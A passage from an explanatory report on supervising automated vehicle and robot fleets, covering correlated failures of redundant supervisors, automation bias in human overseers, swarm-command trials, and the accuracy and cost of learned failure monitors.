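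- One supervisor fails in 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599 of situations.
- Independence predicts that two fail together in 0.00599² = 0.000036.
- They actually fail together in 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, about 70 times as often.

If one supervisor has failed, there is an 83% chance that the situation was a hard one. The other supervisor therefore has about a 42% chance of failing too, compared with 0.6% when we don't know whether the first one failed.

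The backup still cuts failures by more than half, from 0.6% to 0.25%, provided that one correct supervisor is enough. One is enough when either can veto a dangerous manoeuvre, though this causes more false alarms, but not when the supervisors must identify which lane is open. With three or more supervisors, the operator could take a majority vote, but in the hard 1% of situations each supervisor is right only half the time, so the majority is also right only half the time. Adding more supervisors therefore can't bring the failure rate below 0.5%. If each supervisor's error rate in hard situations were 60%, a majority vote among three would be wrong in 64.8% of them, and larger votes would be wrong even more often.

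Eckhardt and Lee also calculated a milder case, in which no input caused more than 10% of programs to fail and the average failure rate was 2 in 10,000. Five programs voting together reduced failures about a hundredfold, but would have reduced them more than a hundred-thousandfold if the programs had failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 programs, compared with 5 if failures were independent.

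### Supervisors that differ on purpose

These results assume that both supervisors come from the same pool, so that what is hard for one is equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If developers build supervisors A and B by deliberately different methods, each has its own difficulty in every situation, and:

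both fail = (mean difficulty for A) × (mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

Covariance can be negative, so two different designs can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the example above, suppose that 1% of situations are hard for A and a different 1% are hard for B. A and B then fail together in 0.000011 of situations, less than a third of what independence predicts. If half of their hard situations overlap, the figure rises to 0.00126, or 35 times the prediction. Most of the benefit therefore depends on keeping the overlap very small.

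Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. They also warn that a very different second design can be so much less reliable that two copies of the better method would be safer. With two-out-of-three voting, using different methods can make matters worse. Airbus used diverse software in its A320 family, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication that catches errors in requirements.

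A fleet might benefit from pairing a learned model with a fixed rule like the reachability calculation for merging cars, since a rule based on speed and distance shouldn't be confused by an unusual-looking scene. Pairing a learned model with a person might also help, if the two tend to fail in different situations. Both suggestions are inferences from the theory, and the operator would have to measure how often the paired supervisors fail together.

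Measuring a low failure rate takes a lot of data. Showing with 99% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 cases without a failure, by a standard calculation that Littlewood and colleagues give, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that versions of a program fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need.

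### The test of independence, and the dispute over it

At lower reliability, an experiment can test whether failures are independent. Knight and Leveson ran the best-known one, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program, from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million more and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

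Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 tests on which two or more failed. There were 1,255, and on two of them eight programs failed together. Programs from different universities failed on the same tests. Some of the joint failures occurred because three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases.

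Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of running several separately written programs and taking the majority result, objected, as did some of his former students. They argued that the programs came from a casual classroom process with too little testing, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that following best practice would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own later experiment, in which identical faults were rare.

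Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. The critics had counted identical faults, but different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and the critics had published no statistical test of whether failures were independent. A NASA group that included one of the critics had run such a test on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

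Knight and Leveson's argument about independence is much stronger than their critics'. The critics' objection about scale has some merit, since the programs averaged only 554 lines, but the critics' own Pascal program was also small, at 1,288 lines. Knight and Leveson never claimed that their experiment showed voting to be useless. Voting cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 for single programs to 0.00004 for groups of three, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

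Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, with AI agents in place of the students. If the 48 programs that passed the initial tests had failed independently, 115 coincident failures would have been expected, but there were 429. Agents from different companies made the same mistake, using the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Taking the majority vote of three programs reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removed errors that only one of the three programs made, but not errors that two of them shared.

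Using a single model for every version makes this worse. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that, on 224 other programming problems, voting achieved less than half of the gain that independent failures would allow, and less than 30% when one model had written every version. In both studies, learned models wrote ordinary software rather than supervising anything, so the results are only indirect evidence of how much learned supervisors' errors overlap.

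### When a more accurate shared model does worse

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that the shared algorithm does better in normal times but much worse after a shock. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that it can do worse even without a shock. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one candidate. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own ranking or buy a more accurate one that is available to both. Under fairly mild conditions, there is a level of accuracy for the shared ranking at which each firm gains by buying it whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither had bought it.

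The same effect can appear in a search by drones. Suppose two drones can each search one of three areas, and a missing hiker is in one of them. A shared model ranks the right area first 70% of the time, while two less accurate models that err independently each do so 60% of the time. When a model is wrong, assume the other possible rankings are equally likely. The first drone searches its model's top-ranked area, and the second searches its model's highest-ranked remaining area. With the shared model, the drones find the hiker 85% of the time. With the two weaker models, they succeed 88% of the time, because when the first drone goes to the wrong area, the second follows a model that errs independently. Using the stronger model for the first drone and a weaker one for the second raises the success rate to 91%.

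A single operator can choose that mixed arrangement, which competing firms may have no incentive to reach. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the total loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The effect arises only when machines choose among options that only one machine can take, such as search areas or charging bays. It has little bearing on a supervisor that signals to hundreds of cars which lane is open, where the main danger is the wider spread of failures.

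### Unavailable or wrong

A supervisor can be unavailable, giving no answer, or wrong, giving a bad one. In the dispute over the 1986 experiment, one of Avizienis's former students argued that a voting system that produces no result because its programs disagree has not produced a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces nothing when it should act has failed. Eckhardt and Lee also count both missing and wrong results as failures, though they accept that a detected failure may be less serious because control can pass to a higher authority.

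Who is right depends on whether the machine has somewhere safe to stop. If it does, silence may cost only a delay.

Backups help much more with silence than with wrong answers, because a vehicle can easily detect that no reply has come. Let q be the rate at which the main supervisor fails, d the share of those failures that something detects, and b the chance that the backup also fails in the same case. Then:

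remaining failures = q × [(1 − d) + d × b]

Suppose the main supervisor is unavailable 1% of the time. Every outage is detectable, so d is 1, and if the backup is down independently 1% of the time, both are down only 0.01% of the time. The backup therefore covers 99% of the outages. Suppose instead that the supervisor is wrong 1% of the time, that the vehicle's checks catch half of the errors, and that the backup has a 42% chance of failing in the same situations, as in the earlier example. The remaining error rate is 0.71%, so the same kind of backup removes only 29% of the errors.

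Designers can keep vehicles from acting on some wrong answers by running two supervisors and stopping when they disagree. Knight and Leveson give two examples, both using ordinary software. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement between two programs disconnected the slat and flap control system, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to land safely. On the railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. In the example where 1% of situations are hard, adding a second supervisor would reduce wrong answers from 0.6% of situations to at most 0.25%, but the supervisors would disagree in another 0.7%. Most of those disagreements would occur in hard situations, so if a fleet met a hard situation together, many of its vehicles could stop at once instead of making wrong manoeuvres.

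A supervisor without a backup is a single point of failure, a component whose loss disables the whole system. A backup removes that weakness only if it has enough capacity and doesn't depend on the same network, power supply or data centre. Suppose a learned supervisor answered all the questions from the fleet of 3,000 vehicles in the previous section, and the operator had cut its human team from 70 people to 10. If the model went down on an ordinary day, the fleet would need 25 answers a minute, but the team could give only 10. The queue would settle at roughly 1,800 vehicles, with an average wait of about three hours.

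### Corrections spread too

Defenders of a shared model can reply that it spreads corrections to every machine as well as errors. A fault that one vehicle would encounter once in ten years appears somewhere in a fleet of 3,000 about every 29 hours. If a correction takes a month, about 25 vehicles encounter the fault before it is corrected, and none do afterward. Drivers who learned only from their own experience would each have to encounter it separately.

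This advantage extends to very rare faults. Littlewood and colleagues cite Adams's study of large IBM systems, in which a third of the faults found each occurred only about once in 5,000 years. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles would encounter such a fault about every 20 months.

The reply is strong when vehicles encounter a fault one at a time, but much weaker when they all encounter it at about the same time, before anyone can correct it. Over time, corrections should therefore remove mostly scattered faults and leave those that appear only in rare, shared events. The average error rate would fall, but the remaining errors could be more strongly correlated.

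Correcting two supervisors together can have a similar effect. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, examine how debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. An operator who trained a main model and its backup on the same list of past incidents would risk making the two models less diverse.

A correction can also be wrong, and a bad one reaches every machine just as fast. Littlewood and colleagues point out that there is no upper limit on the harm a bad fix can do, so the cautious approach is to treat the corrected program as new and count only its record since the change. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would take 4,600 failure-free cases. At 25 requests a minute, the whole fleet would produce them in about three hours, but every vehicle would be exposed to a bad fix. Releasing the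 correction to 30 vehicles first would limit the damage, but collecting the same evidence would take about 13 days, during which the other 2,970 would still have the old fault.

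## Experiments with people supervising automated fleets

An obvious way to check a learned supervisor is to have a person oversee it, since people and models may fail in different situations. But the person has to notice the model's errors, and people are often bad at noticing rare errors in a system that is usually right. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades, mostly with simulators. In every experiment below, a person supervised ordinary software or a simulated aid rather than a learned supervisor, so applying the results to learned supervisors is an inference.

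### Alerts that are sometimes wrong

The simplest aid raises an alert when it detects something that the person could also find by looking. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, studied such an aid in a drone simulator, where the software and the person looked for military targets at the same time. They examined how reliable the software was and how readily it raised an alert. A year later, Wickens and Dixon pooled 20 studies of imperfect aids and estimated that people do worse with an aid than without one if it is right less than about 70% of the time.

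A later experiment fits that estimate. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, asked people to decide whether a signal was present, either alone or with an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved people's judgments.

People also make too little use of good aids. McCarley (2020) tested an aid that estimated its own certainty and would be right about 93% of the time by itself if its misses and false alarms were balanced. People using it still did little better than predicted by the least efficient ways of combining their judgments with the aid's. They also combined judgments much less efficiently than pairs of people.

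The 70% figure would be a poor target for a fleet monitor, because reliability here means the share of all judgments that are correct. That measure is not very informative when trouble is very rare. In the earlier example with 10 dangerous manoeuvres in 10,000, the monitor is right 99% of the time, although most of its alerts are false. A monitor that never raised an alert would be right 99.9% of the time. An operator therefore needs to know both the miss rate and the share of alerts that are real.

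After many false alarms, people respond to alerts more slowly or ignore them. When the system misses events, they spend more time watching the raw information themselves, which leaves less time for other tasks. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) note in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* that false alarms caused more trouble than misses in earlier work on alerts.

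### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency is checking automation less when it is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. It leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the aid raised no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation complacency and automation bias. Complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects both novices and experts, and simple practice doesn't remove it. Automation bias also affects experts, and training and instructions don't reliably prevent it.

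The condition about competing tasks may explain why some experiments find too much trust and others too little. McCarley's participants had only one task, so making their own judgment every time took no attention away from other work. A remote agent with a queue of waiting cars delays the others by carefully checking an answer that is nearly always right, so the results on complacency seem the better guide to a busy operations centre.

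The 2015 experiment by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared two ways a decision aid can fail. Participants ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials, then failed without warning, giving some participants no advice and others wrong advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. This resembles the earlier arithmetic on backups, which cover outages much better than errors. If a learned supervisor drafts an answer about whether a car may pass a stopped school bus, the person reviewing it may get wrong advice, the more harmful of the two failures.

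### Does more automation make failures worse?

Researchers call the share of a task that a machine has taken over the degree of automation. It rises as the machine moves from gathering information to analysing it, then to choosing an action and carrying it out, and also when the machine does more of the work within any of these stages. The lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is the prediction that a higher degree of automation improves performance in normal operation and worsens it when the automation fails.

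Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this prediction in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. It rests mainly on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which used rank correlations (from −1 to 1). More automation correlated with better routine performance (0.51) and somewhat lower workload (−0.24). It also correlated with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34), and with poorer situation awareness (−0.29), meaning a person's knowledge of what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

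The trade-off was much steeper in the six experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. For a fleet, this is roughly the difference between a model that points out which car is in trouble and one that drafts the response. In these experiments, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The −0.90 figure is weak evidence, however, because it appears to come from only two experiments.

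The meta-analysis also counted only whether each difference was statistically significant, not how large it was. Only three of the 18 experiments used experts, and few gave each person several machines to supervise. One that did, a drone study by Cummings and Mitchell, found that neither routine performance nor situation awareness changed with the degree of automation.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the prediction that more automation reduces situation awareness and makes people worse at handling failures. Licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant carried out test procedures manually and with software at three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with automation, and the crews did not handle failures any worse. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation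 design*, Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether the existing data are suitable for designing complex workplaces.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the failure in this experiment was a valve that didn't close. The software that helped the crews never failed. They also objected that:

- there was no measure of routine performance
- with eight crews per condition, the experiment could have missed a real difference
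- the test of awareness asked which measurements were important, rather than what their values were
- the crews themselves reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased.

The point about the valve seems decisive. Working software should help a crew deal with a broken valve, so the result doesn't contradict a prediction about what happens when the software fails. But Jamieson and Skraaning are right that there is little evidence about professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real workplaces.

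Both findings could apply to the same fleet. When a blackout disables the traffic lights, a learned supervisor that still works may help the people working with it, as the procedure software helped the crews. If the supervisor itself fails, those people may do worse than a team that never had it.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The largest field trials with a single human supervisor were part of OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its last exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report on one of the two teams in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* and conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm.

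The commander wore a virtual reality headset showing a model of the town and selected a tactic, such as surveying a building. Dispatch software could then choose suitable vehicles nearby, and the vehicles planned their own routes. Oregon State University compares the commander to a quarterback who calls a play and makes small adjustments. The commander coordinated groups of vehicles, and the dispatch software appears to be ordinary software rather than a learned model.

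Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. An algorithm used these data to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale of 0 to 100, where 60 or above counted as overload and 25 or below as underload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (about 3%) were in overload, and none were in underload.

The overload was spread unevenly. On 16 November, with visitors watching, the commander tried to launch all 91 physical vehicles at once. In the first 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates were in overload, compared with 5% in the rest of the shift. With so many vehicles launching together, many blocked one another, and the commander had to issue extra commands to free them. The longest overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds and came after the visitors had left, while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still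 active, which had been put out of action and which needed new batteries. Regaining an understanding of the swarm therefore seems to have been at least as demanding as giving it orders.

There are several reasons not to apply the 3% figure to other fleets:

- **The commanders.** There were only two, and both had helped develop the system since 2017.
- **The number of vehicles.** On 16 November, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles after the visitors left, but the available fleet then included 30 simulated ones. In the largest deployment, with 140 physical and 60 simulated vehicles, the two commanders worked together.
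- **The measurements.** The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues filled in visual workload with an average from a model of a different task. This could hide peaks in visual workload, and it also raises the lowest estimates, so the absence of underload says little about boredom. The noise meter failed often as well, and stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort.
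- **The other staff.** Safety spotters watched the vehicles, and other people changed the batteries. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) lists five human roles in another OFFSET team, including a "swarm health engineer" who monitored the network and individual machines. In that team, the commander didn't command the swarm directly.

The trials are good evidence that a highly trained person can direct about a hundred machines if software handles the details and many of the machines can fail without hurting anyone. They are much weaker evidence for robotaxis, where each vehicle may have passengers and one unresolved problem can matter. The trials also showed that the swarm depended on shared equipment. On 17 November, problems with the mobile network kept the swarm on the ground early in the shift, and every restart of the network required restarting all the vehicles and the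 dispatch software.

### Requests from several vehicles at once

Experiments on road vehicles use far smaller fleets, but their tasks are closer to remote assistance. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 people with no experience of remote control guide simulated vehicles through roadworks. Between one and four vehicles needed help at once, and the participant had 120 seconds to deal with all of them. The setup could handle seven requests, but pilot tests had shown that four were already very demanding.

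Participants missed more requests, and left vehicles waiting longer, as the number of requests rose. Their workload ratings on a 20-point scale rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four. The study also compared three interfaces, in which participants drew a path with the mouse, placed points for the vehicle to follow, or chose among paths that the system suggested. At the starting zoom level, these methods needed at least ten, seven and three inputs per vehicle, respectively. Choosing a suggested path left vehicles waiting the least and had the lowest workload rating, at 6.1, compared with 8.0 for placing points and 9.7 for drawing.

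This is the best direct support here for letting software draft answers. However, the experiment had no condition in which the suggestions became unreliable, so it did not test for automation bias. The suggestions also made people's answers more alike. The standard deviation of one measure of how far vehicles strayed from the middle of the lane was about 16 with suggested paths, 68 with drawn paths and 87 with placed points. This consistency helps when the suggestions are good, but agents who all choose from one model's suggestions would also be more likely to make the same mistake.

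One participant asked for the display to switch automatically to the most urgent vehicle, which would leave triage to software. In HAVOC, an earlier project that Colley and colleagues describe, 15 people monitored 10 automated trucks and had to help in five events. They complained that they couldn't see all the way around the truck or tell when it was ready to drive itself again. Supervisors can also misjudge what a machine is doing each time they return control to it.

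Changes in the number of machines also affect people. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but participants often rated their workload higher after a small decrease than when the number stayed the same. Accuracy fell when the number increased by eight and rose when it decreased by eight.

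The effects were modest, and software could usually report a missing drone. Still, the experiment suggests that reassigning machines during an emergency could cause problems. If one agent goes off duty and the software moves eight cars to a colleague at once, the colleague may do worse for a while than someone who had been supervising those cars all along.

In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 students and research staff watch one simulated car or drone at a time while up to three others converged on it. Participants had lower situational awareness and higher workload when watching the drone than when watching the car, partly because hazards could also come from above and below. A vest that vibrated on the side of the hazard raised awareness without adding workload.

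That second result calls for caution because participants rated their own awareness. The ratings rose even when the screens were off and people had only the vest. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this rating scale correlates more closely with confidence than with accurate knowledge. A learned model's alerts could similarly make supervisors feel well informed even when they are unaware of hazards the model has missed.

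### Quiet hours and sudden emergencies

Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies how people supervise drones and self-driving cars, argues that robotaxi companies are repeating mistakes the military made with its early drones. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* summarises five lessons she draws. The lessons come from operating experience rather than controlled comparisons, but they cover conditions that short experiments leave out.

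A supervisor's workload can be too low as well as too high. Monitoring many drones can overwhelm a person in an emergency, and the same person may become bored and less alert when nothing happens. In a Physics Today interview, *Q&A* (2026), Cummings describes an experiment in which people drove a simulator for four hours. Their brain activity fell after about 20 minutes on average, even though they were driving the whole time. Someone who only watches would probably do no better, though the experiment didn't test that.

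A learned supervisor could make these quiet periods longer. Suppose a fleet sends 25 requests a minute, the model answers 99% of them, and 10 people share the rest. Each person then gets a request about once every 40 minutes. These would tend to be the hardest requests, and the person would have had little recent practice with easier ones.

The military also had problems with delay and poor design. In one robotaxi incident, a remote worker told a Waymo car to turn left because the light looked yellow in the delayed video, when it had already turned red. A person checking a model's answer against the same video would probably approve the same mistake. Confusing controls led some military operators to shut down a drone's engine when they meant to launch a missile, and Cummings sees a similar risk in companies that use video game controllers to operate shuttle buses.

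Her remaining lessons are to train people for the skills the job needs and to plan for lost contact. Military drones can fly to a safe area or land by themselves when the link fails. Such planning reduces how much depends on the supervisor, whether a person or a model.

Remote operators also need time to regain an understanding of the scene. Colley and colleagues cite work by Cummings and others, who consider it unsafe to expect a remote operator to take over a fast vehicle within seconds and would limit takeovers to vehicles travelling below 10 miles per hour or already stopped at the roadside. This casts doubt on the highway-merging model described earlier, which gave supervisors 5 seconds to take control. The delay matters less for remote assistance, provided that the vehicle has somewhere safe to wait.

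### From the laboratory to the operations centre

Participants in laboratory experiments know that something will happen soon, and it usually does. The table compares the recent experiments with the OFFSET trials on two points that matter for a person overseeing a learned supervisor.

| Study | People | Machines per person | Wait before trouble began | Did the software helping the person give wrong advice? |
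|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colley and colleagues | 23 novices | 1 to 4 | None | Not tested |
| Hunt and colleagues | 34 online participants | 4 to 24 | 2 to 4 seconds | No such software |
| Wang and colleagues | 18 students and research staff | 1 | About 10 seconds | Not tested |
| Adams and colleagues | 2 expert commanders | About 100 | Little, in shifts of 1 to 3.5 hours | Not tested |

None of these studies combined a long quiet period with a rare error by the supervising software, and such an experiment would be hard to run. Suppose a model errs once in 2,000 answers and a person reviews one answer a minute. The person would see an error about once every 33 hours, and an 80-minute session would have only a 4% chance of containing one.

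Researchers can plant errors more often, but then participants learn to expect them. They can instead surprise each participant once, as in the 2015 decision-aid experiment, but this yields very little data per person. Even if 23 participants all caught their one error, the true miss rate could still be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence.

Experiments also need to measure how often reviewers reject correct answers. The model in this example makes 5 errors in 10,000 answers. A reviewer who catches 4 of them but wrongly changes one correct answer in 1,000 would add about 10 new errors, leaving about 11. Adding a person could therefore raise the error rate even if that person caught most of the model's errors. It might still be worthwhile if the errors caught were dangerous or would have affected many vehicles at once.

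Staff in real control centres also do a wider range of work than laboratory participants. *Human Supervision of Autonomous Vehicle Fleet Operations and Associated Passenger Communications* (2026) describes centres whose staff assist passengers, position vehicles around a city, send out crews, and deal with weather, police and emergencies. Complacency appears when people have competing tasks like these. Staff do have more training than most participants, though, and they know the local streets and can ask a colleague. They could therefore handle ordinary requests better than laboratory results suggest, but respond worse to a sudden failure late in a quiet shift.

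An operator could close part of this gap by inserting recorded scenes with known answers into ordinary shifts, including some where the model's draft answer is wrong. If a team of 70 each reviewed one answer a minute, and one review in every 100 was a test, the team would complete about 42 tests an hour. The operator would soon learn how often staff catch planted errors and how often they reject good answers, though staff who knew about the tests might check more carefully than usual.

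## Experiments with learned models as supervisors

An operator who doubts that people can reliably check a learned supervisor might use another model to check it. Whether this helps depends on how often models err and how often they err together, and researchers have measured both directly. In the experiments below, learned models do each of the four supervisory jobs, though usually one at a time and mostly in simulators or on computer tasks.

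### Learned triage for a robot fleet

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied a fleet whose robots all run one learned control policy, the model that turns what a robot senses into movements. A much smaller team of supervisors helps the robots remotely, and each piece of help also becomes training data. Their best method works like this:

1. **Stuck robots come first.** A walking robot that has fallen over, for example, can do nothing until a supervisor resets it.
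2. **Uncertain robots come next.** Several neural networks, trained on different parts of the data, each propose a movement. The more the proposals differ, the more uncertain the policy is.
3. **Robots at risk come third.** A separate model, trained on past failures, estimates the probability that a robot will get stuck.
4. **Supervisors go to the robots with the highest priority.** They stay for a minimum time so that they don't keep switching. A robot with a priority of zero gets no help even if a supervisor is free.
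5. **The answers retrain the policy.** The supervisors' movements join the training data, and the improved policy goes back to every robot.

For an initial period, the method leaves stuck robots idle, because supervisors' time is better spent on demonstrations while the policy is still poor. The triage is partly learned, because models estimate uncertainty and risk, and a fixed rule uses those estimates to rank the robots.

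Hoque and colleagues judged each method by its return on human effort:

return on human effort = (supervisors / robots) × tasks completed / (1 + time spent helping)

The simulations used 100 robots and 10 supervisors, which were trained models rather than people. Two of the three tasks involved walking robots, and the third involved a robotic hand that turns a cube. The method completed more tasks than every alternative, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high. It needed fewer resets in the walking tasks but more in the cube task, possibly because each reset gave the robot another chance to drop the cube.

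Two people then supervised four real robot arms that pushed a cube around a table, and the method's advantage was small. One likely reason is that people often choose arbitrarily among equally good moves. A policy trained on their choices then looks uncertain in situations where it doesn't need help.

Learned triage therefore reduced total failures in most of these tests, but Hoque and colleagues did not measure whether the remaining failures coincided. They also assumed that robots are independent and that supervisors switch between them instantly with a perfect understanding of each scene, which leaves out much of what makes a robotaxi fleet hard to supervise. The return on human effort would be a poor measure for robotaxis. A simulated reset took five time steps, so getting stuck caused little more than a short delay, while a robotaxi crash could do far more harm than any saving in staff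 time could justify.

More recent work tries to do without the human answers. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 real robots pool their own attempts to improve a shared policy, instead of relying on people to keep correcting them. Learning with 96 robots raised the success rate on a phone-packaging task from 79.2% to 98.3%, cutting failures by a factor of about 12. However, a success rate doesn't show whether the remaining failures cluster, as they may when every robot runs the same policy.

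### Models that detect robot failures

A fleet that learns from its own attempts usually needs a way to determine which ones succeeded. Developers increasingly use vision-language models for this. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of these models on recordings of 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, or roughly one wrong judgement in four. Stronger general models have come out since and may do better.

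The models did well when they could judge the outcome from which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success depends on whether parts have made contact, none scored above 0.60. They also tended to judge ambiguous attempts as successes, which would make a monitor miss more failures. Longer reasoning did not correct this, but cropping the video to the relevant part raised the best score by about 2 points.

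Training a model specifically to detect robot failures did not help either. All five specialist models scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. One of them, FailSense, scored 0.50, although *I-FailSense* (2025) reports 90% accuracy on test data that resembled its training data. Part of the drop may come from the earlier test's different focus, which was robots that did something other than what they had been told. Whatever the cause, operators can't assume that a monitor's published accuracy will carry over to their own fleets.

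These models judged finished attempts, but a runtime monitor has to raise the alarm during an attempt. Some runtime monitors read the internal states of the robot's policy. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor that read the part of the policy responsible for movements caught 84% of 77 failures. Similar monitors did worse on a physical robot. In a task with two cups, the best one caught all six failures involving the second cup. It missed all four involving the first because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned to recognise.

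Another approach combines monitors that detect different kinds of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, which uses a statistical check to detect erratic movements and a vision-language model to detect lack of progress. Together they detected every failure in one set of tests, with 13% false alarms. The vision-language model needed video. When given a single image of a robot partway through closing a box, it often classified the attempt as a failure because the lids were still open.

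*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that is ordinary software, a simple timer that raises an alarm when a simulated robot's hand has not moved by more than a centimetre for some time. It did not do obviously worse than the learned monitors, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

| Monitor | Test | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
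| *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* | Real robot, stove | 3 of 11 | 1 in 8 successes |
| *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* | Real robot, cups | 6 of 14 | 1 |
| Sentinel, in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* | Combined monitors | 0% | 13% |
| Timer, in Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues | Simulation, first policy | 12% | 7% |
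| Timer, in Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues | Simulation, second policy | 48% | 7% |

### What an alarm is worth

A monitor can detect most failures and still do more harm than good, because acting on a false alarm interrupts an attempt that would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured this by saving the state of a simulation at many points during each attempt, then replaying it from there with different responses. They ran 128,340 replays. For the simplest response, which is to stop and start again, they derived the false-alarm rate at which a monitor just breaks even. In simplified form:

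break-even rate = p / (1 − p) × d × s / c

Here p is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of those failures that the monitor catches, s is the saving from stopping a failing attempt early, and c is the cost of a false alarm. They measured costs in resets and assumed that a typical successful attempt costs a tenth of a reset.

For the timer with the first policy, p was 0.137 and d was 0.879. Stopping a failing attempt early saved about 0.09 resets, while a false alarm added about 1.24 because the robot had to start again. The break-even false-alarm rate was therefore about 1%, but the timer's rate was 7.25%. The timer caught about two failures per false alarm and needed to catch about 14 to offset it.

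Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested 15 combinations of monitor and setting, and could not show that any of them did better than leaving the robots alone. Most of the same monitors would have passed on the usual measures of accuracy and timing. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the start would be worth using only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. A learned monitor did seem to reduce costs in some settings where robots failed often, with the largest reduction where 34% of attempts failed.

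The overhead also depended on how the robot responded to an alarm. It was between 3 and 13 times smaller when the robot paused, put down any object it was holding, pulled back and then carried on than when it did a full reset.

These monitors mostly increased total cost, but the result depends on the cost of a failure. Every failure in the simulations was a robot that ran out of time, and none caused damage. If stopping early also prevented damage equivalent to 10 resets, catching one failure would offset about eight false alarms. A robotaxi operator could therefore accept many more false alarms than a warehouse operator could. The break-even rate also rises with the share of attempts that fail, so a monitor that increases total cost on ordinary days might reduce it on days when more attempts fail.

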